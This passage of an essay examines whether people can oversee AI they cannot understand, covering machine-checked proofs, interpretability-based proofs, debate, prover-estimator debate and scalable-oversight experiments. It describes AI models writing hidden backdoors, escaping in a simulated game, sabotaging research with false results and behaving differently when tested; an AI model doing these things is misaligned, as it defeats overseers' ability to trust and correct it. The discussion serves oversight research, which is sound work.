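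This makes it safe to accept proofs from an unreliable author. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject the invalid proof and make the model try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

The checker itself could have a bug. Lean limits this risk by using only a small part of its code, the kernel, to check proofs. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that other programs can check the same proofs independently. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

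People who rely on a checked proof have to trust the checker and understand what the proof establishes, but they do not have to understand the proof's steps. The statement proved may be short enough for anyone to read. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs about individual programs.

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most projects. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

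These proofs establish only the stated properties. In one, Claude proved that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error. The result applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. It does not rule out crashes on larger inputs or wrong answers on inputs of any size.

The same is true of `late_fee`. A function that always returned 0 would never return a negative number either, but the library would collect no fines. A more detailed property would be that the fee is 50 pence for each day after the third. If the library wanted to charge from the second day, code that satisfied this property would still be wrong. A checker cannot detect the mistake because it has no information about what the library wanted.

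### The four-colour theorem and Tymoczko's objection

Philosophers were discussing proofs that nobody can read long before AI could write them. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer checked.

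In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could go through all of it. He argued that the computer's part was more like an experiment. Mathematicians knew the machine had given a certain result, and they believed the theorem because they had evidence that such machines were reliable. He compared this with an imaginary community on Mars that accepts theorems on the word of a brilliant mathematician called Simon.

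In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof of the four-color theorem for the proof checker Rocq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts its length at about 60,000 lines. Mathematicians could now rely on a general checker used for many other proofs instead of a program written for this one theorem. They still had to trust that the checker worked, so Gonthier's proof reduced but did not remove the experimental element that Tymoczko had pointed out.

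But a mathematician who checks a long proof by hand can miss an error too, and colleagues who accept the result are relying on evidence that such readers are usually careful. A good checker probably offers more certainty than a tired reader. Tymoczko's objection is stronger if we also expect a proof to explain why a theorem is true, which a list of a thousand successful checks hardly does.

By 2026, AI was producing proofs much faster than people could read them. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The company warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints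 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The other 400 or so need a human reader or someone to translate them into Lean. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need about eight years.

### What mathematicians know about the Riemann proof

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets both conditions for trusting a checked proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that members of the Lean community confirmed within a day that the statement matched the original hypothesis and the proof used no extra assumptions. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Mathematicians therefore know the hypothesis is true but are still working out why.

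Even Alpöge did not fully understand the proof when he announced it. He had chosen the approach, but wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned in a footnote that his summary of those steps might make no sense. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford University, called it outrageous to release a proof in this state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that proving something is now clearly different from understanding it.

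Most mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for the explanation. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and many had already proved other results by assuming it was true. They hoped a proof would contain ideas they could use elsewhere. In a 1994 essay quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should judge their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

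Much of the original proof's length had little to do with its ideas. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the mathematical theory behind it. Volunteers used automated tools to look for code that the final theorem did not use, but could remove only about 8%. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic achieved a much larger reduction with Claude. They replaced terms with their definitions to get one long argument, simplified it across what had been separate files, and then divided it into parts again. Some sections needed entirely new arguments.

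Other people have been writing explanations in ordinary mathematical language, again with help from AI:

| Version of the proof | Length |
|---|---|
| Original Lean code | 17.4 million lines |
| Sernau's readable Lean version | about 300,000 lines |
| Sernau's compact Lean version | about 76,000 lines |
| Two detailed explanations | 1,687 and 1,155 pages |
| Draft explanation by Michael Rubinstein | 265 pages |
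| Rubinstein's outline of the main argument | 15 steps |

The readable Lean version is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version is not always the easiest to understand. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) noted that Rubinstein's 265 pages were incomplete because he had not yet found readable proofs of several intermediate results. Someone who knows only the 15 steps can describe the strategy, but probably cannot say which steps would fail if an assumption changed.

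The outline links prime numbers to elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied for a long time. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the proof's main ideas is to construct objects divisible by so much that they would have to exceed a limit on their size. As a simple example of this kind of conflict, no positive whole number below 1,000 is a multiple of 1,000. Nothing in this description suggests that the proof uses concepts people cannot form.

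This is encouraging for universalists, because people had a one-page outline of the proof within two weeks of the announcement. They needed AI to produce much of the explanatory material, though, and nobody has independently reviewed all of it. The outline is promising, but no person has yet followed the proof from beginning to end.

### Whether the proved statement is the one people wanted

People can still argue about what a correct proof has achieved. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems offers $1 million for a proof that the theory makes mathematical sense and has a property called a mass gap. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the first part, that pure Yang–Mills theory exists.

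A committee of five physicists compared the Lean code's roughly one million lines with the problem and said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem explicitly rules out this form as a solution unless the proof also establishes further properties. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, still called the result a very important milestone.

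Woit accepts that there is a proof, but disputes whether its conclusion is what the problem asked for. People can judge this without reading a million lines of Lean. They have to understand the statement that was proved, the statement the problem asked for, and how the two differ. That takes considerable expertise, but far less memory than understanding the proof would.

People can also be wrong about what a checker has checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, along with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the paper and the code did not match. Hansen thought that the code contained a solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs. If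 so, anyone who read the paper to learn why the checked result was true was reading an argument that Lean had not checked.

### Proofs about neural networks

Programmers usually divide their code into functions with interfaces, but a trained neural network is a large set of unlabeled weights. One can prove something about a network by running it on every possible input, but this is feasible only for very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who understood how a network worked could produce such proofs with less computation.

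Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gives every number a weight and combines the numbers according to their weights. They found that the weight more than triples each time a number goes up by 1, so the largest number has by far the most influence. The network then copies that number to the output.

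There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers, and running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network combines the numbers as a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer for 10, 63, 10, 5 and 20, 63, 20, 5, and for a few similar lists, it must also be right for 10, 63, 20, 5. So the proof only needs to cover lists with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs also rely on how the weights grow and on the copying.

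| Method | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

A better understanding of the mechanism made shorter proofs possible, but these proofs guaranteed less. The explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, so a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the assumed worst case was so bad that the guarantee became useless, though the actual errors were small. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more accurate explanations gave better guarantees.

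This is an early result about a very simple task, and later work has not yet extended it to a complete language model. In 2025 Wu and colleagues studied small networks that learn certain algebraic operations and found that a more detailed explanation improved the guarantee without making the proof longer. Both Wu's group and Gross's had to write their proofs by hand for each type of model.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity in many layers at once as a combination of features. A proof is easier if each feature has a separate effect, but in practice several features often influence the same neuron. The researchers tested the method on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful guarantees for parts of individual layers, but the errors were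 too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

They also trained a crosscoder to reduce these interactions. When they kept only the most important feature at each neuron, this crosscoder preserved about 60% of the performance of the part they examined, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This suggests that researchers can sometimes find a description whose parts are more independent, though the description became less accurate as they reduced the interactions further.

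Tools of this kind can also give misleading explanations. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers often interpret a simpler network that imitates part of the model, instead of the model itself. In one of their examples, the features for a sentence about growing a dangerous microbe concerned pathogens, but after a slight rewording that kept the meaning, they concerned workplace culture. A person who used these features to look for dangerous requests would have missed the reworded sentence.

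Ladner and Althoff measured how many of the 20 most active features stayed the same when they reworded a sentence. For one such tool on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, only about two of the 20 stayed the same in the worst layer after a complete paraphrase. Other tools and models did better. Retraining the tool to withstand such changes reduced the largest error they could not rule out by about 90%, but they could still guarantee stability for only two or three of the 20 features. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

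Their guarantees apply to one layer at a time, because current methods cannot verify a whole language model. A proof about a whole model would also need a suitable statement to prove. This was easy for the small transformers, because the right answer is always the largest number. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* aims for a proof that a language model predicts its training text well, but a model could do that and still give harmful answers. Nobody has a formal definition of an acceptable answer that a checker could use.

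## Whether limited understanding limits oversight of AI

The last step of the tape-length argument is that people cannot oversee what they cannot understand. Mathematicians who accept a checked proof that they cannot follow are an exception, but they know exactly which statement they want proved. People who oversee an AI system want to know whether its behaviour is acceptable, and it is much harder to state exactly what that means. Some researchers have argued that nobody will be able to tell whether a sufficiently advanced AI is behaving acceptably.

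### No general test for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no method can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. The proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. A program can be written to run a second program in isolation and then do something harmful. It will harm people if and only if the second program halts, so a reliable test for harm would solve the halting problem.

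Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any Turing machine and would take the state of the world as its input. They concluded that nobody can guarantee to contain such a machine, although approximate methods might make mistakes rare.

The theorem supports step 5 less than it seems to. Like Rice's theorem, it limits every computer, not just people, and does not settle what people can prove about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) pointed out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

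Alfonseca and colleagues had expected this reply. They argued that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and rich information about the world, so overseers could not restrict it to simple programs. CSER answered that a system can do everything people do without running arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. An accountant with these tools could simulate Turing machines, but nobody thinks this makes accountants unpredictable.

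Advanced AI programs may be so complicated that they have consequences nobody intended, which seems a better reason for concern than the theorem. CSER did not conclude that advanced AI will be easy to predict.

### Requiring systems that people can check

Overseers can restrict which programs they accept. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accepted that no method can judge every AI system. They concluded that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties and, above all, ensure that the systems always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer, so it always halts. If its inputs have L bits, someone could in principle check its output for all 2ᴸ inputs.

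In practice, checking every case works only for tiny inputs. Melo and colleagues suggested that up to around 2⁸⁰ cases is tractable. A billion computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would finish 2⁸⁰ cases in two weeks, but 80 bits hold only ten characters of ordinary text. Agents, which call a model repeatedly and use each answer to decide what to do next, may never halt. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces them to stop.

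They also proposed a filter that avoids the need to try every input. A "judge function" checks each output while the system is running, and the filter replaces any that fail with a default known to pass. The combined system therefore always satisfies the judge function, whether or not anyone understands the network.

Oversight then depends on the judge function, and Melo and colleagues call defining it the main difficulty. If the output should be a probability, the function only has to check that it lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write a function that recognises good medical advice. The filter also has to judge an output before anyone acts on it, and if the output is a computer program, that program may run for years after the system that wrote it has halted.

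The reply does not solve the main problem for trained networks. A network made of layers that halt will itself halt, but no known property of individual layers similarly guarantees that the network's answers will be acceptable. Developers instead train networks on human preferences, or train a second network to block harmful outputs. Melo and colleagues regard both methods as learned versions of a judge function, and note that they have no proof of correctness and may fail on inputs unlike the training data.

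In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objected that systems built to halt can be checked only one at a time. He used Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to argue that no procedure can certify a safety property for all finite machines at once. An AI that rewrites its own code could become a different machine after each check, and he proved that no algorithm can always predict whether a safe system will remain safe after its next change.

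Instead of predicting this, overseers could check each new version before it runs. They would need to prevent the system from changing itself during each check, and to finish the check in a reasonable time. Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking even a single finite system can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. For large networks, that is a more serious obstacle than undecidability.

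### Explanations of a more capable system

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, came much closer to the tape-length argument. He argued that a human mind has only finitely many states, so people can never fully understand possible minds that have far more. He compared people, who can keep about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that keeps a trillion. With infinite time, people might in theory do what the machine does, but he thought this made no difference in practice.

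Yampolskiy's main example is a bank that uses a neural network to decide who gets a mortgage, based on 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that gives all 100 facts and the network's weights is accurate but useless. If the explanation mentions only the two most important facts, people can understand it, but it is inaccurate because the other 98 also affected the decision. He concluded that, except in trivial cases, no explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

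This claim is too strong. The explanation of why the card-sorting program always succeeds is a few sentences long and completely accurate. The claim is probably right about some networks, but overseers rarely need to know everything that contributed to a decision. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the bank's network treats men and women differently. The regulator can change the applicant's sex, leave the other 99 facts alone and see whether the decision changes. Doing this for 10,000 applications would give a good estimate of how often the decision changes, without the regulator having to look at any of the network's weights.

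The test would miss discrimination that works through some other fact, such as an occupation that few men have. To design a better test, the regulator has to understand how the facts about applicants are related, which is much easier than understanding the network.

Yampolskiy also warned that an advanced AI could tell people highly believable lies tailored to each listener's weaknesses. If so, overseers cannot trust an explanation just because it convinces them. They need a test that a dishonest system would probably fail no matter how persuasive it was.

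### Catching a dishonest prover

When a question has an exact answer, a weak checker can test the claims of a much more powerful prover. In an interactive proof, the checker does this by asking questions that the prover cannot predict. This is an exception to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that any supervisor good enough to audit a general AI must be a general AI itself, and so needs a supervisor of its own.

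Suppose a lamp is on when switch C is up and at least one of switches A and B is up. Three of the eight possible settings turn it on, but a dishonest prover claims that four do. With 1 for up and 0 for down, the expression (a + b − ab) × c equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, so the prover is claiming that its values over the eight settings add up to 4. The checker could try all eight, but another method also works when there are too many settings to try.

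The method relies on the expression having a value for any numbers, including ones that don't stand for a switch position. The checker first asks for a formula that gives the total over all settings of A and B in terms of c. The true formula is 3c, which gives 0 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1. These values add up to 3, but the prover has to give a formula whose two values add up to 4, such as 2c + 1. The checker then picks a random number from 0 to 99 for c, say 10. The prover's formula gives 21, while the true total is 30, so the prover must next defend the false claim that the expression adds up to 21 over the settings of A and B when c is 10. The checker and prover then do the same for a and b.

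| Round | Prover's formula | True formula | Checker's number | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2c + 1 | 3c | c = 10 | 21 | 30 |
| 2 | a + 10 | 10a + 10 | a = 4 | 14 | 50 |
| 3 | 2b + 6 | 40 − 30b | b = 3 | 12 | −50 |

In each round, the checker only confirms that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the number the prover is defending. After the third round, all three letters have values, so the checker can calculate the original expression and gets (4 + 3 − 12) × 10 = −50. The prover's value is 12, so the checker rejects the claim.

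The prover can escape only if the checker happens to pick a number at which the false formula and the true one agree. Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. The chance of escaping is therefore at most 1 in 100 in each round, or about 3 in 100 altogether, and a wider range of random numbers makes it smaller. An honest prover always passes. A lamp with 100 switches has about 10³⁰ settings, but the checker would need only 100 rounds. (More complicated expressions give curves instead of lines, which can cross more often.)

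Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a checker who has random numbers and limited time, with only a small chance that the checker accepts a false answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The checker's time and the computer's memory may each grow only as fast as some fixed power of the question's length.

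Someone with pencil and paper could therefore check answers that would take longer than the age of the universe to work out directly. They would not learn which settings turn the lamp on, or why three of them do. The method also requires an exact formula for the question, and no such formula exists for whether a research plan is wise.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar test for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems, each trained to win the debate, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

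"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate between two AI systems to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a move by a very strong program is good. But if two copies of the program finish the game from that position, the beginner can count the score.

One mathematical example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are really 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a half with a wrong count. Alice then divides that half in the same way.

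| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 48–55, 2 in 56–63 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 48–51, 1 in 52–55 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 48–49, 0 in 50–51 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 48 is not prime, 49 is |

The judge only has to check a few additions and notice that 49 is 7 × 7. For the primes below a trillion, 40 rounds would be enough.

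Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two AI systems, if both play perfectly. With only one AI system, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers are easy to check.

They also tried a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the judge chose between only two digits in the debates. However, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and use whichever worked best.

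The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That depends partly on the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and Yampolskiy found it surprising that anyone would want to make people the targets of competing AI explanations. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this risk and suggested using several judges or training people to judge better.

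The judge may also not know the concepts involved. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can probably see that this follows. If the debaters disagreed about whether left adjoints are unique, they would have to continue until they reached something the judge could check.

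### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could beat Alice because he knew which half of each range she had miscounted, but he may have had to count all the primes himself to find out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the 2018 proposal assumed an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed debates that an honest side can win with a much smaller, polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

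In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a related difficulty, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and the honest debater knows that the argument contains a mistake but cannot find it.

For example, suppose Alice falsely says that a certain 2,000-digit number is prime. Her argument is that any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, and she divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob can use a fast test to find out that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and finding them could take far more computing power than anyone has. He therefore knows that at least one of Alice's 1,000 statements is false but not which one. (A judge who knew the fast test could use it too, but many questions have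 no such shortcut.)

If the judge requires Bob to point to the mistake, he will almost certainly lose. But if the judge lets him win just by saying there is a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat any long argument the same way.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find a mistake. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If the number has only one factor in Alice's ranges and Bob doesn't know where it is, he can say that each of the 1,000 statements is 99.9% likely to be true, which fits his view that one of them is false. Alice can't do any better unless she knows where the factor is.

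This also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If the number were prime, all 1,000 statements would be true, but each of Bob's estimates would be wrong by only 0.1 percentage points, too little for a debate to detect. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues therefore assume that true claims have "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than the opponent.

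Many safety claims can be refuted by a single exception. The claim that a program has no hidden backdoor is false if any of its many parts contains one, just as the argument that a number has no factors in 1,000 ranges fails if any range contains one. By contrast, if a candidate won 60% of the vote across 1,000 districts, small errors in the counts would not change the winner.

### Knowing what the computation knows

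Christiano also tried to define how much an overseer has to know. His condition, ascription universality, requires an overseer to be at least as well informed as any computation it oversees. He wanted to find out whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. Corbin and Yudkowsky had disagreed about much the same question in 2002.

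Christiano finds out what the overseer believes by asking it. A computation might not answer questions, so he considers every belief that someone could reasonably ascribe to it based on how it works. For example, we can infer which positions a chess program treats as good from the moves it makes.

He then compares the two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a third party. The overseer is better informed if this person, after learning what both of them believe about any quantity, would always adopt the overseer's estimate. Suppose the overseer thinks a design is 70% likely to have a security hole, while the computation's implied estimate is 5%. The third party should also think that it is about 70% likely. In symbols,

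𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ]

where 𝔼 is what the third party expects, 𝔼¹ is what the overseer expects, X is the quantity, and Φ is whatever the third party has learned about the beliefs of the overseer and the computation.

No fixed overseer could meet this condition, because some computation will always contain knowledge the overseer lacks. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's resources grow with the computation, and hopes the overseer will need only slightly more than the computation uses.

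If a computation designs a computer with a secret backdoor, and we can reasonably infer that the computation expects the backdoor to work, an overseer that meets the condition will know about the backdoor too. Trained networks are a harder case because training may select a rule that predicts well for reasons nobody understands. The rule's record is evidence that it works, so the overseer can't ignore it and has to work out everything it implies about each new case.

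This definition makes precise the claim that oversight requires understanding, but it does not require any one person to have all of that understanding. The overseer could be a large team of people with AI assistants. The limits of individual memory would then matter only if they also limited the team, as they would if some ideas could not be divided into parts that one person can grasp. Christiano called the definition preliminary, and nobody has shown that any practical overseer satisfies it.

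The condition is also stricter than some tasks require. People can safely use a chess program that contains far more chess knowledge than they have, because they don't need any of that knowledge to tell whether the program is doing harm. The condition makes more sense when overseers cannot tell in advance which parts of a system's knowledge might matter.

### Overseeing a stronger model

Experiments can show how oversight works when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees, but so far only on fairly simple tasks. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should win about ten times out of eleven.

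From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the overseer:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

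A debate judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, which partly explains why debate looks much better than the others. The estimates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, because the best and worst of the 14 models were only 274 points apart. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

In most of the debates, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were not much better at misleading them. In the Backdoor Code game, ability helped the attackers more than the overseers because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Overseers were no less likely to detect a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it.

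Engels and colleagues also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer in some game would beat an equally capable opponent 97% of the time, and each side's skill at the game rises one point for every point of general ability. By their formula, the overseer would beat a model 1,200 points stronger 3% of the time. If seven steps cover the same gap, each overseer faces an opponent about 171 points stronger and wins 92% of the time, so the chance that all seven succeed is 57%.

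That is a large improvement, but a 43% chance of failure is hardly acceptable if failure would be a disaster. Extra steps do not help if the game favours the stronger side's role even when both sides are equally capable. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model becomes trustworthy once someone has overseen it successfully.

Earlier experiments on debate alone had better results. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), asked people questions about a story they could not see. People were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after reading a debate between two models that had seen the story. When language models were the judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. But these judges lacked information, and might have understood the story well if they had read it. The results are weaker evidence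 that debate would help judges who could not follow the relevant reasoning even with all the information.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raised doubts about the reliability of debate judges. In its debates, one set of instructions fixed the evidence and conclusion of each speech, and another controlled only how the speech connected them, so debaters could present the same case in different styles. If style alone can change a verdict, an honest debater may lose to a dishonest one who knows the judge's biases better.

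### What decision-makers have to understand

Companies already have to decide whether to release models that nobody fully understands. One argument for releasing a model is that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. This argument requires little understanding of how the model works, because overseers don't have to know whether the model would try to cause a catastrophe if it can't. The argument no longer applies once a company builds a model that is capable of causing one.

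Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, described what a company would have to show if its AI could do serious damage. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate. Its argument for safety would need to support four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
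2. Doing well at debate means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while people are using it.
4. Some errors are tolerable in the work it does.

Obfuscated arguments and biased judges could both undermine the second claim. The fourth claim depends more on the task than on the agent, and people can often assess it without knowing anything about neural networks.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) were concerned that a safety argument might look convincing even though nobody had understood it, because people are under pressure to approve systems quickly and AI can now write much of the documentation. They proposed that decision-makers show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they framed it that way.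 For each, they would have to be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

Unlike Yampolskiy, Barrett and colleagues accept simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. They tried the method on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They devised tests of understanding for the company's decision-makers but have not yet given the tests to anyone, so it isn't clear whether they would detect someone who had merely memorised the right answers.

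Their list of abilities resembles the definition of understanding in the tape-length argument, but it applies to the reasons for trusting a system. Those reasons may be much shorter than the system, but people still have to understand them, just as they have to understand the statement of a checked proof.

### Where oversight can do without understanding

People can oversee a system they do not understand if they can say exactly what counts as success and have a reliable way to check it. For example, a school could let an AI write its timetable using a method too complicated for anyone to follow, because it is easy to check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Proofs and interactive proofs extend this to results that nobody could check directly.

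People can also judge something without understanding how it works if they will see the results soon, can repeat the test many times and can tolerate some mistakes. Doctors gave people aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They could see that it worked. A company could similarly judge an AI that answers customers' questions by checking a random sample of its answers.

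Overseers cannot rely on sampling to find rare, serious failures. If a system does something disastrous in one situation out of a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the system can recognise a test, even a million tests might miss it. Overseers then need either a proof that covers every situation or enough understanding of the system to know where to look.

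Overseeing AI without understanding is hardest when people want advice about a decision they can make only once, such as how to reform a country's pensions over the next 50 years. They cannot test the advice first, and they may disagree about what a good result would be. A debate between AI systems could help if the disagreement comes down to facts that people can check or values they can compare. But if the best argument for a plan depends on many considerations that make sense only together, and nobody can hold them all in mind, people can still follow or reject the advice, but they cannot tell whether it is good.
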